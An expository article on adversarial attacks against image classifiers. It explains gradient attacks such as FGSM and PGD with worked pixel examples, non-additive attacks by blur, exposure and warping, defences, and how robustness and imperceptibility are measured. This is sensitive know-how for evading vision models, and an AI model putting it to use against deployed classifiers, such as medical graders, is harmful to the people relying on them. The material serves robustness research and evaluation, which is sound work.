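# Blur, exposure, rain and warping as adversarial perturbations, compared with additive noise

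## Bounded additive noise and the defences built around it

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "robin" or "school bus". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic, using numbers called weights that are learned from labelled pictures. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker chooses so that the model gives a wrong answer while a person would still give the right one. Research has focused on additive perturbations, in which the attacker adds a small amount of noise to the picture and can change each pixel independently. Researchers designed most defences with this kind of noise in mind. A non-additive perturbation transforms the picture, for example by blurring, brightening or warping it, and the attacker tunes the settings of the transformation instead of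 the individual pixels.

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who searched in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for the smallest change that would make a network output a label they chose. They made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, label pictures of various subjects "ostrich" by adding changes that a viewer can hardly see. Their experiment on handwritten digits showed that the size of a change explains little by itself. The network still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise strong enough to make them barely readable, but it misclassified all of them under optimised noise roughly a sixteenth as strong.

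### The attacker's optimisation problem

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers x, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The classifier turns x into a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. A loss function J(x, y) measures, as a single number, how badly those scores fit the true label y. The loss is close to zero when the network is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

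The tool for doing so is the input gradient, written ∇ₓJ. It is a list as long as the image itself, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that one pixel value went up slightly. Backpropagation, the same routine that drives training, computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network. With δ for the noise image and ε for its permitted size, the attacker's problem is:

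maximise J(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision by Guo, Qian and colleagues, still defines an adversarial example as x + δ under a constraint of this form. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of δ, and *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the three in common use. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the square root of the summed squared changes, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. These norms permit quite different noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 limit of 1.0 lets an attacker change one value from black to white, or a thousand values by 8 grey levels out of 255 each. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets every value change by 8 levels at once.

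### The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

The cheapest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1. An L-infinity bound limits the change to each pixel value separately, so if the loss were linear near x, the most effective attack would change every value by the maximum amount, in whichever direction raises the loss.

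If three pixel values are 120, 45 and 200 on the 0–255 scale, the bound is 8 levels, and the gradient entries are 0.020, −0.005 and 0.001 per level, FGSM moves the values to 128, 37 and 208. To a first approximation, the loss rises by 8 × (0.020 + 0.005 + 0.001), or about 0.21. Three values contribute little, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Goodfellow and colleagues used this sum to explain adversarial examples. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the output shifts by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs while the largest change to any pixel stays at ε. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average. In their best-known demonstration, they changed the output of GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, with an ε of 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

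A network's loss does not really follow a straight line, so a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step length, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point in the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. For an L-infinity bound, projection clips each value to within ε of where it started. With α set to 3 levels, the first step moves the three pixels above to 123, 42 and 203. Suppose the third gradient entry has turned negative at this new point. The second step then gives 126, 39 and 200, and the third gives 129, 36 and 197. The first two values are now 9 levels from their start, so the projection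 clips them to 128 and 37. PGD finishes at 128, 37 and 197, whereas FGSM raised the third pixel to 208, past the point where increasing it helped the attack.

Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD finds the most damaging noise available or just some damaging noise. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence is good for the region they searched, an L-infinity ball around the original image, but it doesn't apply to images outside that ball.

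### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD both need the input gradient, which cannot be computed without the network's weights. An attack with full access to the model is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model. Some papers still let the attacker submit images and read back labels or probabilities, while others forbid even that. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise testing every defence in the white-box setting, following the principle from cryptography that a designer should not rely on the method staying secret. They also advise using adaptive attacks, which are redesigned for the particular defence, because many defences only hide the gradient and leave the network as easy to fool as before.

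Keeping a model secret protects it even less because an adversarial image made with one model often fools another. An attacker can therefore train a substitute, attack that, and send the resulting image to the real target. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that images that fooled one small digit classifier fooled another between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair. Attacking several substitutes together makes transfer more likely. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) reproduces an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which noise optimised against four photograph classifiers left a fifth, not used in the attack, with an accuracy of 0 to 6%. The noise was fairly strong, averaging about 17 grey levels.

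Papers usually report an attack's success rate, the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong. For a targeted attack, which aims at one particular wrong label, only that label counts as a success. Carlini and colleagues point out that some authors attack only images that the model originally classified correctly, while others do not. Success rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable. The corresponding measure for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under a stated attack.

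### Why the field adopted a norm bound

Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, suggest that additive attacks became dominant partly because addition is easy to optimise. The gradient with respect to the noise equals the gradient with respect to the image, and clipping enforces an L-infinity limit exactly. A norm bound is also easy to state and check. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness is falsifiable only once researchers have specified what the attacker may do, and a bound such as "no pixel changes by more than 8/255" specifies this precisely.

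Scoring a classifier on altered images requires the correct label for each one, and paying people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive. Goodfellow instead reused the original image's label, which is safe only if the alteration is too small to change what the picture shows. The choice of norm matters because L2 can rate noise that leaves a digit legible as larger than the difference between two digits. In a comparison on handwritten digits, he found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in L2, while a 4 with legible random noise on it was 4.8 from its clean version. L-infinity ordered the cases correctly, with a distance of 0.3 for the noisy digit and 0.76 for the closest pair of different digits.

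Researchers have not fully agreed on what the bound should capture. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued from measurement precision that because an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, a classifier should not react to smaller changes. Mądry and colleagues wanted the allowed set to roughly capture perceptual similarity. By 2018 Goodfellow was calling this a misconception. He argued that the bound should be as large as possible without changing the true class, whether or not anyone can see the noise, and described the whole exercise as a toy game for basic research.

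Norms are a poor measure of how different two images look to people. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable but counts as a large change in any of these norms. They found well over fifty defence papers that limit the attacker to small changes under a norm, but could not find one real system whose attacker would need the changes to be invisible. For example, someone pirating a boxing match can visibly crop the stream, and someone in disguise only has to avoid looking suspicious. Carlini and colleagues accept that the setting is "highly limited", but defend it on the narrower grounds that a model that fails against tiny noise will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. However, a model that withstands tiny noise may still fail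 when the attacker blurs or shifts the image x instead of adding noise δ to it.

### Three families of defence

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images the trainer runs an attack such as PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, with θ for the weights and S for the set of allowed perturbations:

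minimise over θ the average, across images, of [ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described above, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. The method assumes only that δ belongs to S. Mądry and colleagues used an L-infinity ball for S and suggested richer notions of similarity for future research. If the inner maximum is small after training, no perturbation in S can do much harm, but the formula does not constrain how the network handles images that perturbations in S cannot produce.

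Purification cleans the image before passing it to an unchanged classifier. DiffPure, introduced by Nie, Guo and colleagues in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), does this with a diffusion model, a generative network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images step by step. It adds enough random noise to drown the attacker's pattern, but not so much that the object is lost, and then runs the diffusion process in reverse to recover a clean image. Their analysis treats the perturbation as small local structure added to the image, and their bound on the distance between the purified and clean images includes the norm of δ, although they present purification as making no assumptions about the form of attack. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) states explicitly that diffusion can serve as purification if one regards the adversarial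 signal as noise.

Certification aims at proof. In randomised smoothing, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe it, the defender makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise of strength σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the top class wins a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up p₂, the answer provably stays the same for every δ with an L2 norm below

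R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R comes to about 0.64. In practice the defender estimates the shares by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty. The theorem assumes nothing about the network and a great deal about δ, which has to be additive and shorter than R. Cohen and colleagues prove that this is the most one can get from the vote shares alone: for any longer δ, some classifier with the same shares would change its answer.

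Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, described the successful defences of their day as tailored to a single perturbation type. Under the rules of Carlini and colleagues, an attack that uses blur or warping does not break a defence if the change falls outside the defence's stated limits. Such an attack does show that the protection the defence claims may be of little use in practice.

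### Common corruptions

Common corruptions are natural or random degradations, such as those a camera produces, that nobody has optimised against the model. Robustness to them is measured as an average, whereas adversarial robustness is measured in the worst case. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as the average probability of a correct answer on a corrupted input c(x), with each corruption c weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the world. A few thousand random samples estimate this average well but are nearly useless for finding a worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion.

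Hendrycks and Dietterich built two test sets that researchers still use. ImageNet-C takes the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with a thousand object classes, and applies 15 types of corruption at five severities each, which makes 75 versions. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes. The types fall into four groups:

| Group | Corruption types |
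|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic deformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Blur, brightness changes and elastic deformation also have adversarial versions. The benchmark sets their strength and shape by a fixed procedure, with some random variation, and tests every model on the same corrupted images. An attacker would instead use the model's gradient to set the strength and shape.

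The usual summary score, mean corruption error, is a model's total error over the five severities of each corruption type, divided by AlexNet's total on the same images and averaged over the 15 types. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network, scored 76.7 in the 2019 tests. Most of that gain came from its better accuracy on clean images, since the extra errors from corruption had hardly shrunk from one generation of networks to the next.

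Recent papers apply the sets in different ways, which complicates comparison. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports results only at severity 5, the harshest level. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because corruption at that level often hides the object altogether. It also counts 19 corruption types, which matches the original 15 plus the one extra type that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for each group.

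## What changes when an image is transformed instead of having noise added

An attacker can use the same kind of gradient that FGSM and PGD use to search for noise to search the settings of a transformation, such as the width of a blur or the distance each pixel moves. Measuring how much the image has changed is harder, because a norm can be larger for a barely visible shift of the picture than for noise that some viewers notice. Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for norms.

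### The general form of the attack

Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, write the attacker's problem in a form that covers noise and transformations alike. With J for the loss, it reads:

maximise J(f(x, ε), y) over ε, subject to ε ∈ Ω

The function f takes the original image and a list of transformation parameters, ε, and returns the altered image. Here ε stands for everything the attacker tunes, and the allowed set Ω is the limit, whereas in FGSM and PGD ε is itself the size limit. Nan and colleagues require Ω to contain only settings that leave the meaning of the picture unchanged. If f(x, ε) is x + ε and Ω is a norm ball, the problem is the usual additive attack. Other choices of f give non-additive attacks.

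| Kind of change | Altered image f(x, ε) | What the attacker tunes | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | x + ε | A noise value for every pixel value | A norm of ε |
| Filtering | x ∗ ε | The weights of a blur kernel | The size of the kernel |
| Scaling | x ⊙ ε | An exposure map of brightness factors | The distance of the factors from 1 |
| Moving pixels | x read at p + ε(p), for each position p | A displacement field | The longest displacement |

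The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using the weights listed in the kernel. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two images value by value. *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery* (Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) used the scaling form against classifiers that grade eye disease from retinal photographs. Weather is a mixed case. The snow attack in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) lays flakes over the picture, but the attacker tunes their direction and intensity, not each pixel.

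The attack works much like PGD, but it takes steps in ε and stays within Ω. It starts from the setting that leaves the image unchanged: zero noise, zero displacement, a brightness factor of one, or a kernel with all its weight on the centre pixel. To find the gradient for one parameter, the attacker multiplies each pixel's input gradient by the rate at which that parameter changes the pixel, then sums the products. This requires an f with usable derivatives, so Kang and colleagues had to make the rounding step in JPEG compression differentiable before they could attack through it.

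An attacker who can only adjust a single brightness factor raises the loss less per level of pixel change than one who can adjust each pixel separately, and so needs larger changes to have the same effect. In the FGSM example, the three pixel values were 120, 45 and 200, with gradient entries of 0.020, −0.005 and 0.001 per level. Raising the brightness factor changes each pixel in proportion to its value, so the loss rises at a rate of 120 × 0.020 − 45 × 0.005 + 200 × 0.001, or about 2.4 per unit of the factor. Brightening by 4% moves no value by more than 8 levels and raises the loss by about 0.095. FGSM raised it by 0.21 within the same 8 levels because it could darken the second pixel while brightening the other two. Brightening by 15% would raise the loss by about 0.36, but it would move the third pixel by 30 levels.

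### The objection that every change is additive

Any altered image x′ equals the original x plus a difference image δ = x′ − x, so blur can be described as a particular noise pattern. Nan and colleagues accept this, but argue that a defence against noise may not cover blur, because δ may be so large that a norm ball around x wide enough to include x′ also includes images of other classes. A defence that has to give one answer across the whole ball would then be wrong for some images in it, and a purifier that searches the ball for a clean image may settle on one that shows something else.

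*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) applies Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change of colour saturation separately to a photograph of a rose hip, scaling each change to an L-infinity size of 240/255. All three resulting pictures still show a rose hip, but a fourth change of the same size produces a picture of another class. Therefore, no L-infinity limit can admit the first three changes and exclude the fourth.

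The reply works only for transformations above a certain strength. A defence that holds for every change of up to 8 levels per pixel also holds for any brightening of up to about 3%, since 3% of 255 is just under 8. A certificate with an L2 radius of 0.64, as in the randomised smoothing example, covers much less. On a uniform mid-grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, it guarantees that the answer stays the same only for brightening of up to about 0.33%.

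There is a further difference, which doesn't depend on size. An additive attacker may put the same δ on any picture. When the attacker transforms the image, δ depends on what the image contains:

- Scaling by a factor s gives δ = (s − 1)x.
- Filtering gives δₚ = Σ kₚq (x_q − xₚ), summed over the neighbours q of pixel p, if the kernel weights k sum to one.
- Moving pixels gives δₚ = x(p + εₚ) − x(p).

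Multiplying a black pixel's value leaves it black. Blurring or warping a patch of even colour does nothing, because neighbouring pixels are identical. An attacker using blur therefore has to work with the edges and textures already in the image, whereas additive noise can add a pattern to a clear sky.

The set of reachable changes is also usually much smaller. Noise on a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 free parameters, while a uniform brightness change has one and a three-pixel kernel whose weights sum to one has two. However, a transformation with a separate setting at every pixel also has many parameters, and how much it differs from noise depends on how they are restricted. When Cheng and colleagues let the exposure factor vary freely from pixel to pixel, the pictures looked like ordinary adversarial noise. They then made exposure vary smoothly. Guo and colleagues got the same result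 with motion blur when they gave each pixel its own kernel, and then made all pixels of an object share one. Kang and colleagues likewise smooth their displacement field, which would otherwise have two free parameters per pixel.

Muthukumar and colleagues take a middle position: they keep δ but give up the norm. Their measure, projected displacement, asks how far δ carries the image towards pictures with a different true label. For each direction u that leads to another class, let g be the distance one can travel along u before the label changes. The score is

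d(x, δ) = the largest value, over all such u, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the length of δ measured along u. A change that goes straight towards another class scores 1 when it reaches the boundary. Heavy blur can score low because it points elsewhere. In practice they estimate the directions from training images of other classes. The measure replaces the norm as a guard against changing the label, but it wasn't built to tell whether anyone would notice the change.

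### Four changes under the same norms

The mismatch between norms and transformations shows up in very simple pictures. Consider again a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 255, and make four changes:

- Add or subtract 8 levels at every value, as FGSM does.
- Brighten a uniform grey of 120 by 15%, which raises every value by 18.
- Take a picture that is 50 on the left and 200 on the right, and move the vertical edge sideways by one pixel. One column changes by 150 and the rest stays as it was.
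- Blur the same edge with a three-pixel box, which replaces each value with the average of itself and its left and right neighbours. Next to the edge, 50, 50 and 200 average to 100, while 50, 200 and 200 average to 150. The two columns beside the edge each change by 50, and the flat areas do not change at all.

A column holds 224 pixels with three values each, so moving the edge changes 672 values. The L2 size of this change on the 0–1 scale is (150/255) × √672, or about 15.2. The other figures are calculated the same way.

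| Change | Values altered (L0) | Largest change (L-infinity) | L2, on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 8 levels | 150,528 | 8 | 12.2 |
| Brightening grey by 15% | 150,528 | 18 | 27.4 |
| Moving an edge by one pixel | 672 | 150 | 15.2 |
| Three-pixel blur across an edge | 1,344 | 50 | 7.2 |

Measured in L2, the brightening is the largest change and the blur is the smallest. The moved edge is by far the largest in L-infinity but the smallest in L0. The usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows the noise and excludes the other three changes, even though the blur is smaller than the noise in L2. Someone who has not seen the original would have no reason to doubt the brightened grey or the moved edge, since a grey of 138 and an edge one pixel further along are as ordinary in a photograph as the originals.

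The figures also depend on the picture. Shifting a picture of a plain wall by one pixel changes nothing. In a picture of one-pixel stripes with values of 50 and 200, the same shift changes nearly every value by 150, which gives an L2 size of about 228. The three-pixel blur has an L2 size of zero on the wall and about 152 on the stripes.

Real photographs behave in the same way. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two small CIFAR-10 pictures that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted until a classifier mistook a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the L2 distance from the original was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the largest change to any value was at least 0.87 out of 1. Conversely, *Is current research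 on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that removing a few important edges or corners can change what people see while the norm stays small.

### Image-quality scores

Researchers who doubt the norms often report an image-quality score instead. The 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues lists three that compare the altered image with the original: PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

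PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, equals 20 × log₁₀(255/r) decibels, where r is the root-mean-square change in grey levels. Higher values mean closer images. Of the four changes above, the noise scores 30.1 dB, the brightening 23.0, the moved edge 28.1 and the blur 34.6. For images of the same size, r is proportional to L2, so PSNR ranks the changes the same way L2 does.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows at the same position in both images. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means identical. With μ for the mean of a window, σ² for its variance and σₓₓ′ for the covariance of the two windows, its usual form is

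SSIM = [(2μₓμₓ′ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μₓ′² + C₁)] × [(2σₓₓ′ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σₓ′² + C₂)]

The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The constants, about 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0–255 scale, prevent division by zero. Brightening the uniform grey from 120 to 138 gives an SSIM of 0.99. Adding random noise of plus or minus 8 to the same grey gives about 0.48, because the noise creates texture where there was none. PSNR ranks the two changes in the opposite order.

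LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained neural network and compares their internal activations. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes scaling the activations to unit length at each layer and position. The differences between the two images' activations are then multiplied by weights that researchers fitted to human judgements of similarity. Lower values mean more similar images.

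All three scores assume that a position in one image corresponds to the same position in the other. After a shift, the positions no longer match, so the score compares the dog's ear with the background behind it. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse image and its slightly transformed copy. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy. LPIPS depends less on exact position but has a similar weakness. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), adversarial noise of 8/255 produced about the same LPIPS distance as cropping two pixels and resizing.

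These scores can overstate or understate how much a blur changes what a viewer sees. Motion blur spreads a moving object over pixels that used to show background, so the pixel-by-pixel error is large even though a viewer sees ordinary movement. A slight blur of a mostly flat picture can score too well. In the example above, it gets the best PSNR of the four changes even though it softens the only edge in the picture. Guo and colleagues declined to judge their motion-blur attack by norms, PSNR or SSIM, arguing that the altered image no longer lines up with the original.

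Even for noise, these scores are weaker evidence than they look. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average LPIPS of 0.09 and SSIM of 0.85 at a limit of 8/255, against 0.40 and 0.47 at 32/255. It does not call any of the images imperceptible, because a low score shows only low measured distortion. The two scores can disagree. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), two versions of an attack were equally effective and had nearly the same SSIM, about 0.96, but their LPIPS values were 0.24 and 0.38. JPEG compression had lower LPIPS values despite leaving obvious artefacts.

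A score becomes even less reliable once an attacker optimises against it. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* proposed a limit on LPIPS distance in place of a norm bound, but *E-LPIPS* (2019) had shown a year earlier how to exploit such a limit. Its attack pulls an image as far as possible towards an unrelated picture while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original equal to that of a slightly noisy copy. The result looks quite different from the original to a person. *E-LPIPS* also produced tiny changes that cause a large LPIPS distance, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible changes often overturn the judgements of several such metrics.

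BRISQUE is computed from the altered image alone, which avoids the alignment problem. It measures how far an image's statistics depart from those of natural photographs, and lower values mean a more natural picture. Guo and colleagues chose it for their blur attack for this reason. On retinal photographs, Cheng and colleagues found that BRISQUE can rank attacks in the opposite order from SSIM. The more transferable of their two exposure attacks reached an SSIM of only 0.7 at best, while the best noise attack reached 0.95. The same exposure attack had a BRISQUE score of around 20, which was better than that of every noise attack.

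BRISQUE scores an image without comparing it to the original, so it can't measure how much the attacker changed or whether the correct label is still the same. A clean photograph of a different eye would score well. Cheng and colleagues report that their more transferable attack tends to overexpose the retina, and we can't tell from a good BRISQUE score whether a doctor could still grade the disease from such an image.

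### What people notice

A perturbation can be "stealthy" in two senses. It may be invisible, so that a person cannot tell the altered image from an unaltered one, or it may be visible but unsuspicious, as when a person sees that a photograph is blurred or dark and thinks nothing of it. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are attempts to measure invisibility. BRISQUE is closer to a measure of unsuspiciousness, although natural image statistics are a poor proxy for a person's suspicions. A separate requirement is that people still give the image its original label, and even an obvious change can meet it.

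Sharif and colleagues tested the label requirement in 2018 with 399 participants, who sorted digits or small photographs into ten categories. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool only a classifier, and a third saw images altered by about the same amount, measured in the same norm, but designed to mislead people as well.

| Norm and size | Unaltered | Altered to fool the model | Altered to fool people too |
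|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4–5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the share of answers that matched the true label. A member of the team altered the third set of digits by hand in a photo editor. The study shows that a small norm does not guarantee an unchanged label, at least at these sizes. An L-infinity size of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, three times the now-common limit of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be unable to mislead people under lower limits.

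At lower limits, the main question is whether people notice the noise. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that viewers almost always miss the smallest perturbations they tested, but sometimes detect noise of 4/255 and 8/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared the visibility of four attacks on models that answer questions about images, all with a limit of 16 levels. Ten people each looked at 40 images, ten from each attack. They were told that half the images were perturbed and had to pick the 20 most suspect. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because participants had to pick half the images, the percentages only rank the attacks and are not detection rates. The ranking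 still shows that noise with the same L-infinity limit can differ a good deal in visibility.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of changes without a norm bound. It collected ratings from 346 people on six attacks, three that recolour the image and three that use diffusion models. Each participant rated 50 unaltered and 50 attacked photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack counted as imperceptible if its average rating was within 0.2 of the average for unaltered photographs, and no attack came close to meeting this threshold. The unaltered photographs averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, depending on the experiment, and the attacked ones between −0.52 and −1.69. Part of the gap may arise because the attacks targeted a network trained to resist noise of up to 4/255, which may take more conspicuous changes to fool.

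Fazlija and colleagues also compared the human ratings with 15 scores that measure an image against its original, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. The best, a recent score called TOPIQ, rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3 with the human ratings, and the correlation was near zero for three of the attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4o mostly rated the attacked images as modified, as people did, but its average rating for one diffusion attack was 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while the human average was −0.52.

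This is strong evidence against claims that colour and diffusion attacks are invisible. It is weaker evidence about blur, rain or underexposure, which the study did not include, and it provides very little evidence about whether a visible change arouses suspicion. The participants knew that some images had been altered, and the instructions counted image filters as alterations. The study also used heavily corrupted ImageNet-C pictures as an attention check, and participants who failed to rate one as modified were considered inattentive. By that standard, a badly blurred photograph is modified whether or not anyone would find it odd in a phone's camera roll. Testing whether visible changes arouse suspicion would require showing people the images during an ordinary task and seeing whether they object.

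### Budgets without a common unit

An attack's budget is a limit in grey levels for noise, a kernel size for blur, a range of brightness factors for exposure, and a displacement in pixels for warping. No fixed formula converts one budget into another, because the effect of a setting depends on the image. As the wall and the stripes show, the same three-pixel blur can change an image by any L2 distance from zero to about 152.

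Giving different blur attacks the same parameter value doesn't make them comparable, because the parameter can measure something different in each. Guo and colleagues used a value of 15 for every blur they compared, for fairness. For defocus blur, 15 was the kernel size. For Gaussian blur, it was the standard deviation, which makes a much wider blur, since about a third of the weight along any one direction falls more than 15 pixels from the centre. In their own attack, it was the maximum number of shifted copies that the attacker could average into the picture.

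The comparison by Cheng and colleagues has a similar difficulty. They varied the noise attacks by their limit, from 16 to 64 grey levels, and the exposure attacks by step size, from 0.005 to 0.1. Step size controls how far each update moves, so the final change also depends on the number of updates. To compare how well the attacks transfer between models, they chose a noise limit of 32 and a step size of 0.01, which they judged to give similar image quality. But the more transferable exposure attack had ranked below the best noise attacks on SSIM and above all of them on BRISQUE, so matching on one score alone could have led to different settings.

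Kang and colleagues tried to build a common scale out of the difficulty of defence. The sizes they used for training ran from 2 for one attack to 612,000 for another, which says nothing about relative strength. Noise of 8 at every value, for example, has a size of 8 in L-infinity, about 3,100 in L2 and about 1.2 million in L1, the sum of all changes, if one measures in grey levels. For each attack and size they therefore trained networks against that very attack and recorded the best accuracy that any of them kept. They then chose six sizes per attack so that these accuracies followed roughly the same pattern across attacks. A model's score on one attack is

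UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the best trained accuracies at the same sizes)

UAR stands for unforeseen adversarial robustness. If a model keeps an average accuracy of 30% where specially trained networks keep 60%, it scores 50. Testing a wide range of distortion sizes matters. A network that Kang and colleagues had trained against L2 noise appeared to resist small warps but failed against large ones, so testing only small warps would have made the defence look effective.

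The scale's unit depends on the network and training method used to obtain the reference accuracies, so better training would change it. The scale also measures how hard an attack is to defend against, not how visible it is, so two attacks at the same point on it could look completely different to a person.

Anyone who calls one attack "stronger" than another therefore needs to state what was held equal, and anyone who calls it "stealthier" needs to give a success rate and specify which of the two senses of the word is meant. In *SCOOTER*, for example, a recolouring attack called Natural Color Fool fooled the target network on 92% of images but received the worst human rating, −1.69. The diffusion attack AdvPP received the best rating, −0.52, but succeeded on only 8% of images. Each attack ran at a single setting, taken from its original paper, and a milder recolouring might have succeeded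 less often but received a better rating.

Plotting each attack over its whole range of settings gives a fairer comparison. Guo and colleagues did this for motion blur, comparing BRISQUE scores with success rates. As the noise attacks became more successful, their BRISQUE scores rose, indicating less natural images, while the scores of the blurred images stayed low. This supports the claim that the blur attack keeps natural image statistics at high success rates. Testing whether people would accept those images as ordinary blurred photographs requires human raters.

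## Attacks that blur or denoise an image

Blurring and denoising an image have opposite aims, but software can do both by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. An attacker who controls the weights can use either operation to change the label a classifier assigns.

### Kernel prediction

In their 2020 paper on motion blur, Guo and colleagues write the new value of pixel p as

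x′ₚ = Σ kₚq · x_q, where Σ kₚq = 1

Both sums run over the pixels q in a neighbourhood of p, including p itself. The weight kₚq sets how much of pixel q goes into pixel p. Kernel prediction means computing a separate kernel for every pixel instead of using one fixed filter for the whole image. Graphics researchers had already trained networks to do this to remove noise.

If the weights follow a bell curve centred on p, the formula gives Gaussian blur. For example, in a row of three pixels with values 50, 50 and 200, weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 change the middle value from 50 to 87.5. Equal weights inside a disc give the blur of an out-of-focus lens. If no weight is negative, the new value lies between those of the darkest and brightest pixels in the neighbourhood, because the weights sum to one.

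The attacker follows the gradient. Moving a small share w of the weight from a pixel p to its neighbour q changes p's value by w · (x_q − xₚ), and the loss changes by that amount times p's gradient entry. Take the three pixels from the FGSM example again, with values of 120, 45 and 200 and gradient entries of 0.020, −0.005 and 0.001 per level, and treat all three as neighbours. Brightening the first pixel raises the loss, so the attacker moves 10% of its weight to the pixel at 200, which brightens it by 8 levels to 128. The second pixel would have to get darker and the third brighter to raise the loss further, but blurring can't do this because they are already the darkest and brightest of the three. The blur attack therefore raises the loss by only 0.16, compared with 0.21 for FGSM with changes of the same size.

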